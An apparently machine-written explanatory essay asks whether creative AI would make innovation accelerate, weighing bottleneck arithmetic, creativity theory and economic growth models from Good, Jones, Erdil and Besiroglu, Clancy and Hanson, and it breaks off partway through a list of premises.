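# Would creative AI make innovation accelerate?

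## The question and the terms it depends on

Innovation happens when people put a new idea to use and it changes what they can do or produce. An invention is the idea before anyone uses it. Economists regard innovation as the main source of long-run economic growth, so a change in its pace would have wide effects. Artificial intelligence (AI) might cause such a change. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to produce text, already propose research hypotheses and product concepts. People who forecast AI's effects disagree about what a much larger supply of such proposals would achieve.

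One argument for acceleration is that new technology begins with original ideas, which come from a limited number of trained people. Machines that could produce original ideas would lift that limit, because software is easy to copy and runs day and night. Some of the resulting inventions would be better machines, which would produce further ideas, so innovation might keep getting faster. Economists express this reasoning in an equation that relates technical progress to research effort and the existing level of technology.

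The counterargument, called the abundance argument here, is that ideas are not scarce. People already think of far more things to try than anyone could pursue, as the economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Myth Of Creativity* (2006), so progress depends on choosing among ideas, testing them and getting them into use. If that is right, more ideas would add little, whether people or machines produced them.

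The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also comes from the words "idea" and "creativity", which the two sides often use to mean different things.

### From a problem to a product in use

The path to an innovation has five stages: choosing a problem, generating ideas, selecting among them, testing, and putting the result into use. Thomas Edison's incandescent lamp went through all of them.

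Inventors had known for decades that an electric current could make a thin conductor glow. Edison chose a more specific problem, how to make a lamp cheap and durable enough to light homes from a shared supply, as gas already did. Choosing that problem was itself creative work. Albert Einstein and his colleague Leopold Infeld thought that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023).

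Idea generation means producing new candidate ideas before anyone knows whether they are good. For Edison's lamp, the candidates were materials for the filament, the thin strip that glows. They included metals such as platinum and many kinds of plant fibre turned to carbon by heat. Selection means deciding, before any test, which candidates deserve time and money. Edison's staff had to shape each filament and seal it in a glass bulb with the air pumped out, so they could not try every material they thought of.

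Testing shows whether an idea works, and can be done by proof, program run, experiment, trial or use. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton notes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) that a viable filament for Edison's lamp had to meet several specifications at once, and that test filaments often failed one or more of them, such as durability. Even with a working lamp, Edison still needed generators, cables and paying customers before he could light homes. His Pearl Street power station in Manhattan opened only in 1882, about three years after the first successful carbon filaments.

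Real projects go back and forth between these stages, and a failed test often suggests the next idea. Psychologists still find it useful to separate the stages because different causes affect each one. But their lists tend to stop early. The one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy runs from preparation through generation, insight and evaluation to "externalization", when the creator gives the idea a concrete form, so it would leave out the power station in the lamp example.

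Business research divides the stages of innovation differently. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) follows a new product from ideation through screening and testing to consumer insight and diffusion, treating screening and testing as one stage. For this question it is better to separate them, because testing can take years while screening, or selection, can be quick. People select ideas without evidence of whether they work, and testing produces that evidence.

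### Two senses of creativity

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, observed in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010) that people use the word "creativity" in different ways and can misunderstand each other as a result. In a narrow sense, creativity means only generating ideas, so a person or program that produces many unusual proposals is creative even if all of them are useless.

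Most psychologists who define creativity use what they call the standard definition, which requires a creative product to be both new and valuable. Immanuel Kant had already recognized that novelty isn't enough, because there can be "original nonsense". A random string of letters, for example, can be new. Creativity in this sense requires some ability to tell good ideas from bad ones, since otherwise the valuable ones would turn up only by luck. Some philosophers reject the requirement of value. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that an elaborate torture device could be creative even if it killed its victims too soon to serve its purpose. Their objection is about what to call creative. Value matters for innovation under either definition, because people do not keep using an idea that does nothing for them.

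"New" is ambiguous as well. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, distinguishes an idea that is new to the person who has it from an idea that nobody in history has had. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare used the image first, but the girl's remark is still imaginative. Ideas that are new in this personal sense are common. The sociologist Howard Becker, in *Creativity is Not a Scarce Commodity*, asserts that creativity occurs everywhere, and he has a strong case if he means ideas that are new to whoever has them. It does not follow that good ideas that are new to the world are common too.

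Boden also sorts creative ideas by how they come about. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space. A conceptual space is a set of rules, usually unwritten, that permits many more results than anyone has yet produced. She compares exploration to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was already on the map. She thinks professional scientists and artists, even the most celebrated, mostly do this kind of work.

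Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms with two open ends, and Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop that rule to propose that benzene was a ring. His proposal opened up aromatic chemistry, which other chemists explored for many years. Ideas of this kind are the most likely to be the scarce ones, since a single transformation can make many later ideas possible. They are also the easiest to reject. Boden's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, whose contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever, a deadly infection after childbirth, by washing their hands. His case gives some support to each side, because the idea was rare and valuable, but the failure came after he had produced it.

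Boden concedes that the distinction between exploring and transforming is not sharp, because even a small rule change allows something that was impossible before.

She uses computers to separate the narrow sense from the full one. In 2009 she wrote that a computer can combine stored concepts in new ways endlessly, but that it is hard to generate and prune the combinations so that many of them are worth having. She attributed this difficulty to computers' lack of the rich store of knowledge that every adult has. LLMs have since absorbed an enormous amount of written knowledge, so this part of her diagnosis is out of date, but the combinations still need pruning.

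### Variation, evaluation and retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell made pruning central to his theory of creative thought. In 1960 he proposed that new knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention, meaning that a thinker produces variants without knowing which will succeed and keeps those that do. A search is blind in Campbell's sense if the searcher does not know beforehand where the answer lies, so it need not be random and could go through every option in a fixed order. Campbell later tried the word "unjustified" instead of "blind", which is perhaps closer to what he meant.

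Simonton, the theory's most prolific advocate among psychologists, has since put it in mathematical form. He describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1. The probability that the idea comes to its creator straight away is *p*, its final usefulness is *u*, and *v* is how much the creator knew in advance about that usefulness. The creativity of the idea is then

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*).

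An idea that was unlikely to come to mind (*p* = 0.1), proved very useful (*u* = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (*v* = 0.5) scores about 0.4. Because the terms are multiplied, an idea scores zero if it is obvious, useless or one whose value the creator knew from the start. This last condition matters for innovation because, if Simonton's definition is right, the creator of a highly creative idea could not foresee its worth, so someone has to find out what it is worth. This conclusion follows from the definition and is not based on data about actual research.

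Critics of the theory object that creative people are guided by what they know rather than searching blindly. One critic, the psychologist Robert Sternberg, likened the theory to a conventional religious faith. Simonton concedes that he damaged the case by treating "blind" as "random" and by calling the theory Darwinian, a label Campbell had avoided. His current version treats foresight as a matter of degree. An idea is fully "sighted" when it comes at once, it works, and the creator knew it would work. This seems sensible, since an experienced chemist does not try compounds at random, and the better her foresight, the fewer failed attempts she makes.

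Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, applied the same scheme to AI in a 2026 speech. He said that discovery requires a system to produce different options (variation), test them (evaluation) and keep using what works (selective retention). According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks "ordinary" generative AI lacks the evaluation step. By "ordinary" he means models that do not evaluate their own output as they run. Such a model may produce something new and good, but it has no test to separate that result from the rest.

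Sutton's claim is narrower than the headline, since it allows an LLM with the right tools to be part of a discovery system. The evaluation this requires can come from a person who picks the best of several images, or from a clear goal such as a checkmate, a formally valid proof or a program that runs correctly. Sutton considers several existing systems capable of true discovery because they have such an evaluation loop, including the Go program AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code. The Decoder calls it an open question how far this extends beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

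Perone, by contrast, thinks on his blog about automated discovery that the main thing missing is creativity, specifically the ability to generate hypotheses. Roberta Raileanu, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a related point in a talk that the investment firm Air Street describes in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026). The most capable research agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) can propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, read the result and try again, but they do not reliably make conceptual leaps. These views conflict with Sutton's less than they seem to, because Perone has in mind discoveries that needed a completely new framework, which is Boden's transformational kind, whereas Sutton is asking what turns any novelty, large or small, into a discovery. A system could produce plenty of ordinary variation and still be unable to make conceptual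 leaps or exercise judgement.

The debate about innovation has the same ambiguity. People who expect creative AI to speed up technology tend to imagine machines that produce good ideas, and perhaps also select and test them. People who say the world already has enough ideas tend to mean suggestions, most of which nobody has evaluated. Both could be right, since the world could have too many suggestions and too few good ideas. Hanson dismissed the fashionable "creativity" revolution, but he also wrote in *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (2006) that simple growth models suggest very rapid growth in an economy with intelligent machines. These views are consistent because a machine that can do every stage of the work differs from one that only produces suggestions.

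### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the stage of a process that limits total output, so expanding other stages barely helps. If a laboratory has a hundred ideas a month and can test ten, testing ten more a month would double what it learns. A hundred more ideas of the same quality would add little, because the laboratory could still test only ten.

An example with invented figures also illustrates this in terms of time. A project lasts 100 days, the problem has already been chosen, and the stages run one after another.

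| Stage | Days out of 100 | Speed-up of the whole project if the stage took no time | Speed-up if the stage took half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea generation | 5 | 1.05 times | 1.03 times |
| Selection | 15 | 1.18 times | 1.08 times |
| Testing | 50 | 2 times | 1.33 times |
| Putting into use | 30 | 1.43 times | 1.18 times |

With instant ideas, the project takes 95 days instead of 100, a speed-up of about 1.05. Halving the testing time instead cuts the project to 75 days, a speed-up of about 1.33. In general, if a stage takes a share *a* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*k*) times faster. This formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a whole machine.

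The bottleneck also moves as stages get faster. Once testing takes 25 days instead of 50, putting the result into use is the longest stage, at 30 days out of 75, and further gains in testing help less than before. De Freitas and colleagues expect a similar shift in companies that adopt generative AI, with selection under more strain as ideas become easier to produce. Screeners with too much to read rely on mental shortcuts that disadvantage unusual proposals, and they may mistake an LLM's fluent prose for quality, so more ideas could make selection worse. Better use of ratings is a partial remedy. The same article describes work by Kireyev and colleagues on 153 idea contests with over 74,000 submissions. A model that combined past expert ratings with LLM ratings found every finalist after reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than a ranking by average expert score required, though most of the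 gain came from weighting the human ratings better. This evidence concerns contests and consumer products, and scientific research may differ.

The time-share example, which seems to favour the abundance argument, assumes that machine ideas are no better than the old ones. The result changes a good deal if they are better. Suppose one test in ten succeeds and each test takes five days. The project then needs ten tests on average for each success, which account for its 50 days of testing. If twice as many ideas work, the average falls to five tests and 25 days, and the project speeds up by a factor of 1.33, the same as if each test had taken half as long. If the team also has to generate and select a new idea for every test, the time spent on those stages halves too, the total drops to 65 days, and the speed-up is about 1.54.

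Getting the same mix of ideas instantly would save five days, while getting ideas twice as likely to work would save at least 25. The larger saving comes from having fewer failed tests, each of which still takes five days. It depends on creativity in the full sense, because a thousand extra ideas of the usual quality would leave the success rate at one in ten unless somebody could pick out the better ones before testing.

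### A one-off speed-up and acceleration

The example so far shows only a one-off speed-up, in which the rate of innovation rises to a new level and stays there. In acceleration, the rate keeps rising because earlier innovations raise it further. If a field produces ten innovations a year (the numbers are again invented), a new instrument that permanently doubles the rate raises that to twenty a year. If instead each year's innovations make the next year's work 10% more productive, the field produces only eleven in the second year, but it passes twenty in the ninth and reaches nearly a hundred in the twenty-fifth.

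A few years of fast progress can look like acceleration even if the rate of innovation will later level off. Suppose the rate climbs from ten to fourteen, then to sixteen and seventeen. If each gain continues to be half the one before, the rate will never pass eighteen. Earlier innovations still raise the later rate in this case, but by less each time. Telling the two paths apart requires knowing whether the gains shrink from one round to the next.

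Bottlenecks limit the gains from both faster idea generation and better ideas. If idea generation in the 100-day project doubled in speed ten times, as a succession of better AI systems might allow, the project would still take just over 95 days because the other stages would take as long as before. Better ideas can save more time, but this gain is also limited because the success rate of tests can't exceed 100%. If every test succeeded, the project would need one five-day test instead of ten. With the other stages unchanged, it would take 55 days, a one-time speed-up of about 1.8 times.

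For innovation to keep accelerating, the other stages would therefore have to keep improving, for instance through shorter tests and faster adoption, unless the gains came from elsewhere. They could come from running more and more projects in parallel, with machines doing work that now needs staff, or from ideas that each bring a larger benefit than the last. The 100-day example leaves out the last two possibilities because it follows a single project and counts every success as equal.

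## The argument that creative AI would make innovation accelerate

The best-known form of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

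Good (1962) had described the effect on science more concretely a few years before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He supposed that the hard step was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but giving it the potential of a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to that cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. He expected science to move far faster than it ever had, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machines might reach a ceiling, where they would be very useful stores of information but produce work that looked uninspired. In a note at the end of the essay, one of the book's editors objected that some scientific problems might be so intractable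 that even an excellent machine would make slow progress on them.

Good got the date badly wrong, but that does not count against his reasoning. He did not think the computers of his time had much imagination. In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he says that people have the advantage in imagination, and machines in speed and accuracy at routine calculation. Today's version of the argument starts from the possibility that machines have caught up in imagination, or soon will.

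It also replaces Good's single machine with a large population. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a data center", although he too expects slow experiments and other outside factors to limit what they achieve. In slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) describes a similar scenario. Billions of virtual research assistants, each a hundred times faster than a person, invent better chips and robots, and the robots then take over physical work. The economist Noah Smith makes the case at more length in an October 2026 essay on his site Noahpinion, where he predicts a golden age of science over the next few decades.

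These versions share five premises:

1. Technical progress comes from new ideas.
2. New ideas come from creative minds.
3. Creative minds are scarce and slow to train.
4. AI could supply creative minds in any number.
5. Some of the inventions of these artificial minds would be more and better AI.

The conclusion is that innovation would keep speeding up. Without the fifth premise, the argument supports only a one-off speed-up, as if we had suddenly added a million scientists. Even with that premise, innovation would keep accelerating only if the gains didn't shrink too fast from one round to the next. The argument also assumes, though its supporters rarely say so, that more ideas can make up for a shortage of laboratories, patients, materials and whatever else research uses.

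### Scarce researchers and unread literature

Smith supports the premise of scarcity with evidence about who becomes a researcher. The most able people tend to enter research first, so a country that greatly increases its number of researchers lowers their average ability. He cites a 2024 estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this effect had reduced average researcher ability in the United States by 37% to 53%. Copies of a program do not get worse as their number grows, but they may all propose the same things, so a million copies might contribute less than a million different scientists.

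The other part of the premise is that researchers need more and more training. In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. He called this the burden of knowledge. Newcomers respond by studying longer and specializing more narrowly, so they need larger teams to cover a problem. Jones found in his data that inventors had become older at their first invention, more specialized and more likely to work in teams. Each generation faces the burden of knowledge again because children don't inherit their parents' training. Smith argues that AI removes it because a system can quickly absorb an entire literature and show human scientists where the frontier lies.

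A machine that has read everything might also find ideas that no specialist has read widely enough to have. In 1986, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that one group of scientists may publish that A affects B, and another that B affects C, while nobody reads both and notices that A might affect C. He called such a connection "undiscovered public knowledge."

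Swanson's example was Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes constrict in the cold. Medical papers reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick, with platelets that clumped easily. Papers on nutrition reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two literatures barely cited each other. Swanson, who was not a doctor, read both and proposed that fish oil might help. A small controlled trial later found that it helped patients with the primary form of the condition, but not those whose symptoms came from another disease.

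In Boden's terms this is combinational creativity, and every published paper adds to the material available to combine. Smith describes a recent OpenAI project that used the same approach on a much larger scale. Thousands of AI agents each took one gene disruption from an atlas of the mouse brain, analysed how cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. OpenAI estimated that people working through the disruptions one at a time would need months to a year for a comparable analysis. The agents reproduced findings that human analysts had made, and their judgements of novelty and value agreed with those of experts who did not know the source. These are OpenAI's claims about its own system, and the project produced a list of leads for further experiments.

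Swanson's case and OpenAI's therefore support the premise that valuable ideas go unnoticed for lack of readers, but they do not show that finding the ideas was the slow part of innovation. Fish oil had to be tested in a trial before anyone could know that Swanson was right.

The premise that AI could supply every kind of mind needed has less support. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into stages and find that the returns to AI differ between them. Design tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, bring large gains, while tools that generate questions bring subtler ones. The three economists treat human judgement as indispensable where data are sparse. Smith concedes that AI seems to be progressing more slowly at open-ended conceptual work than at other research tasks. He would bet against people remaining essential to that work for much longer, but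 he says they might remain so for a long time.

### The ideas production function

Economists test whether the loop in the fifth premise would accelerate with an equation called the ideas production function. In its simplest form it is

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *S* × *A*^(−*β*).

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort from people and machines together, and *α* is a constant that sets the scale. The last factor, 1 divided by *A* to the power *β*, describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If *β* were zero, a fixed number of researchers would raise technology by the same percentage every year. With *β* above zero, that percentage shrinks each year because people have already made the easier discoveries.

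Better technology can also raise research effort, since scientists use computers and instruments. The simplest assumption is that effort grows in proportion to technology, so that *S* = *kA* for some constant *k*. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *k* × *A*^(1−*β*).

If *β* is below 1, the exponent is positive, so the growth rate rises with *A* and progress accelerates. If *β* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. If *β* is above 1, the growth rate falls, because discoveries get harder faster than the research machines get better.

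| *β* | Growth rate after technology and effort have both doubled | Increase in effort needed to keep growth constant while technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times the old rate | 1.4 times |
| 1 | the same as before | 2 times |
| 2 | half the old rate | 4 times |
| 3.1 | less than a quarter of the old rate | 8.6 times |

Estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply a *β* near 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. That is far too high for this channel alone to make innovation accelerate. If inventions improved research machines in proportion to technology in general, growth would still slow down.

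There are two ways to avoid this result. Effort might grow much faster than technology, by a factor of at least 8.6 each time technology doubles. Computing power has grown far faster than technology as a whole, so this is possible if chips can do the work of scientists. The value of *β* might also be lower for machines than it has been for people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests that AI may make a large stock of knowledge less of a burden by making earlier work easier to retrieve and recombine, though the evidence so far is anecdotal. If average researcher ability has really fallen, that also explains part of the apparent rise in difficulty, and identical machines would avoid this decline. It isn't clear that either effect would bring *β* from 3.1 to below 1. The value differs between fields, though, and might be different for improvements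 in AI software.

### Reinvesting output in machines

The calculation so far leaves out money. A richer economy can buy more research, and if machines can do the work of people, it can also buy more machines to serve as workers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that buying workers in this way can produce acceleration even when ideas become harder to find at the rate Bloom measured.

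Their model has output *Y* depending on technology and on capital *K*, which includes machines, buildings and computers:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*γ*.

The important quantity is the exponent *γ* (they use another letter), which is 1 if doubling the capital doubles output at a given level of technology. A value of 1 is plausible once machines can replace workers, because a company could then double its production by building an identical second factory. In today's economy the second factory also needs a second workforce, so doubling the capital alone raises output by much less. A common rule of thumb sets *γ* equal to the share of income that goes to capital, about a third.

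Growth then accelerates if 1/*β* + *γ* > 1, assuming that doubling the research effort doubles the rate of discovery. Suppose output doubles in an economy that spends fixed shares of it on machines and research. Spending on both doubles too. In the long run, twice the research raises technology by a factor of 2^(1/*β*), which is 1.25 if *β* is 3.1. If *γ* is 1, the doubled capital multiplies output by 2, and the better technology multiplies it by another 1.25. Output is then 2.5 times as large, more than the doubling that started the round, so the next round of investment is proportionally bigger and growth speeds up. Since 1/*β* is about 0.32, growth accelerates for any *γ* above 0.68.

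The same condition explains why economic growth has not already become explosive. With *γ* at a third, the sum is about 0.65, well short of 1. Extra output has led to more machines but not more people, and birth rates have limited how fast the workforce could grow.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider a case in which technology does not improve. They use the price of computing hardware and the brain's rate of computation to estimate that running an AI worker equal to a person might cost around $15,000. At that price, an economy that invests a fifth of its output could grow by more than 30% a year just by adding AI workers, which they call explosive growth.

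This last calculation shows that growth can be fast without innovation, since no one in the model has a new idea. Even in the version with research, the condition depends mainly on whether machines can replace labour, which requires many abilities besides originality. An AI system that produced brilliant hypotheses but couldn't weld a pipe, care for a patient or run an experiment would leave *γ* well below 0.68. If machines took over all cognitive work, and that work earns about half of labour's two-thirds of income, *γ* would rise to about 0.67 by the same rule of thumb. That is just below the threshold, and the rule errs on the high side because it assumes that abundant inputs can replace scarce ones fairly easily.

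Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their main reasons for doubt are regulation, slow-growing inputs such as land and energy, and the pace of automation. They add that the forecast applies growth models to conditions well outside those in which economists have tested them.

### When ideas cannot stand in for tests

The argument assumes that one input can replace another, and economists measure how easily it can with the elasticity of substitution. If the price of testing rises by 10% relative to the price of generating ideas, and researchers cut the ratio of testing to idea generation by 5%, the elasticity is 0.5. At zero, they cannot change the ratio at all, as with left and right shoes. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other.

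An elasticity of 0.5 gives a simple formula for research effort:

effort = 1 / (*a*/*C* + (1 − *a*)/*T*).

*C* is the amount of creativity, *T* is the amount of testing, and *a* is the weight of creativity, between 0 and 1. If both inputs start at 1, effort is also 1, and *a* equals the share of research spending that goes to creativity. In the table, testing stays at 1 while creativity grows.

| Creativity (*C*) | Effort if *a* = 0.5 | Effort if *a* = 0.2 |
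|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1.25 |

Unlimited creativity at most doubles research effort when creativity accounts for half of the work, and at most multiplies it by 1.25 when creativity accounts for a fifth. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in creativity. When *T* is 1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, which we used to calculate the speed-up of the 100-day project, but with shares of cost instead of shares of time.

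Putting these numbers into the ideas production function weakens the outlook further. If effort doubles once, the growth rate of technology doubles at first. Further advances then become harder sooner than they otherwise would have, and with *β* at 3.1 the growth rate drifts back to where it was. Technology ends up 25% higher than it would have been without the extra effort, or about 7% higher if *a* is 0.2. In this model, a one-time increase in creativity therefore raises the growth rate only temporarily.

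The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited creativity multiplies effort by only 1.35 when *a* is 0.5 and by 1.10 when *a* is 0.2. At 0.75, the multiples are 8 and 1.95. At 1 the ceiling disappears, but a hundredfold increase in creativity still raises effort only about 2.5 times when *a* is 0.2.

Two things could raise the ceiling without changing the elasticity. First, people who used to think up ideas could move into testing once machines do their old job. If creativity was half of the work and everyone who did it moved, testing would double and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. This works only to the extent that testing is short of staff, rather than equipment such as a particle accelerator or time such as five years to follow patients. Second, better ideas would help, as they did in the 100-day project. A machine that doubled the success rate of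 tests would in effect double *T* as well as raise *C*.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts the same considerations into a general model of research. He finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These correspond roughly to *a*, *C* and the elasticity in the formula above. All three can differ between designing software and developing cancer drugs, so a single answer for "research" is likely to mislead.

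### Weak links

Charles Jones has applied this reasoning to the whole economy under the name "weak links." When a product needs many tasks, the worst-performed one limits its value, however well people do the others. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. They estimate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so infinite productivity in software would raise output by at most about 2%. Cognitive work accounts for roughly a third, and infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by less than a fifth.

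US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that many of these technologies also automated part of the work of creating ideas, through better scientific instruments, and that none of them changed the long-run growth rate. The computing power of an ordinary desktop has increased about 100 million times since the early 1970s, but its users' productivity has plainly risen far less. Jones also considers it possible that growth would have slowed without these inventions, in which case AI might be the next one needed to keep the rate at 2%.

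In the abstract of his essay on the subject, Jones lists the human decision about what hypothesis to test among the tasks that still hold computers back. Choosing a problem in this way is creative work, so if machines could do it well, they would remove one of Jones's own weak links. His examples therefore partly support the idea that original thought is scarce, but they also imply that the next weakest link would limit the gain.

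Jones and Tonetti's full model includes the loop from the acceleration argument, in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. They set the difficulty of finding ideas close to Bloom's estimate and simulate two futures. They do not conclude that growth will stay at 2%.

In the first case, machines keep improving as fast as the private business sector has since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second case, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The infinity is an artefact of the mathematics, but it means growth has no upper limit in the model. Jones and Tonetti mark their figures as preliminary, and slides Jones showed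 in May 2026 already put growth in 2040 at 13% in the fast case.

In this model, weak links delay acceleration but don't rule it out. Growth eventually slows only if a fixed set of tasks can never be automated, in which case it falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the slow scenario, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not the weak links are permanent, so nobody could tell from the growth figures in that period which case was true.

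These results depend on uncertain inputs. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in which decade, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that 87% of US productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. The figure falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises above 100% if it is 0.5. In their model, automation also proceeds at the same pace in research as in the rest of the economy, because research simply uses some of the economy's output. The model therefore cannot represent the case in dispute, in which machines learn to do science before they learn manual work such as bricklaying.

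Coey's reply to Jones and Tonetti focuses on such simplifications. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have good reason to aim research at the tasks that hold them back. The model also treats ideas about AI like ideas about anything else, so it can't describe AI improving itself. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and he doesn't calculate how much they would change the result. His point about aiming research at bottlenecks seems the strongest, since firms already direct research towards whatever is expensive.

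Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes the timing. Once machines replace human labour in every task that growth requires, the difficulty of replacing people no longer limits growth, though things like energy still do. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers around 2030 and economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The logic is sound, and Jones's model gives the same result once no human tasks remain. But the date depends on a large extrapolation from trends in computer benchmarks to physical work. The forecast also requires much more than creative AI, because machines would have to do physical jobs such as rewiring a building.

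### How many tasks must machines take over?

In June 2023, the magazine Asterisk published *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, who writes a running review of research on innovation. They discussed whether AI that can perform most or all human tasks would raise growth to at least ten times its usual rate for a decade or more. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance and Clancy 10% to 20%.

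Clancy used a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which inventing something takes many tasks, from forming theories to working out how to manufacture the product, and none can be skipped. If machines do half of the tasks instantly, the other half take as long as before and progress is no faster. If the displaced workers retrain and join the remaining tasks, those take half the time and progress is twice as fast. If machines take over 1% of tasks each year while every task also becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel and the economy grows at a steady 2%, much as it did in the twentieth century. Growth becomes explosive only if machines take over tasks much faster than that or take over all of them.

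Besiroglu replied that partial automation can still achieve a lot, because digital workers are computations on chips and people can buy more of them. If machines could do 75% of tasks, he thought that about ten times as many digital workers would match the effect of doubling all human inputs. Whether he is right depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, three times as many would be enough. At the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, no number would be enough if people stayed in their old jobs, because output could not exceed 1.8 times its original level. If everyone moved to the remaining quarter of tasks, the limit would rise to 16 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and about 7 times at 0.3. Besiroglu's own estimate, an increase of one or two orders of magnitude, assumes that workers move in this way.

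An increase of that size happens only once, so its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. A sixteenfold rise over ten years is growth of about 32% a year, while over fifty years it is less than 6%. Besiroglu expected the increase to take a few decades at most, because the computing power used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months. Clancy answered that this computing power had already grown 100-million-fold in a decade without any visible effect on economic growth. He also pointed out that growth had not accelerated when machines replaced dockworkers and human calculators, even though firms could build as many of those machines as they liked. Besiroglu explained that earlier machines each automated a small segment of production and required expensive changes to everything around them. An AI system that can do whatever a person can might take over many tasks at once.

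Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow the spread of AI. These included physical work, raw materials, missing training data, licensing rules, customers who prefer dealing with people, and rivalries in which each side's AI cancels out the other's. He said that no single one was enough to prevent explosive growth, but that they would add up. Industries without bottlenecks might progress explosively and then become so cheap that they made up very little of the economy. Besiroglu thought that investors would target these obstacles because removing them would be so profitable.

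They also disagreed about testing. Clancy observed that research alternates between theory and trial, and that trials involve waiting for diseases to progress or rockets to be built. Besiroglu proposed spending more to save time, for example by launching tens or hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Better experimental design and accurate simulations could also reduce the number of trials. He acknowledged that designs tested in parallel can't benefit from each other's failures. Clancy called these answers speculative, and in 2023 neither of them had data on how much time such methods would save. Besiroglu finished by recommending a probability of explosive growth between 25% and 75%, assuming AI exists that can do nearly all human work.

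## The argument that people already supply more than enough creativity

Clancy doubted explosive growth because of the work that remains after someone has an idea. Hanson had gone further in *The Myth Of Creativity* (BusinessWeek, 2006). He wrote that we are already "up to our eyeballs" in creativity, and that a society wanting more innovation might need less creativity.

He was replying to Richard Florida, whose best-seller *The Rise of the Creative Class* credited progress to cities that welcome bohemian self-expression. The essay is a short opinion piece with no data, and it is not about AI. Its argument has five premises:

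1. The artistic creations and intellectual insights that people most admire matter little for economic growth.
2. Large inventions such as the steam engine are rare, and several people tend to make each one independently, so one visionary fewer would matter little.
3. The innovations that matter most are millions of small changes to everyday procedures, which people think of as they work.
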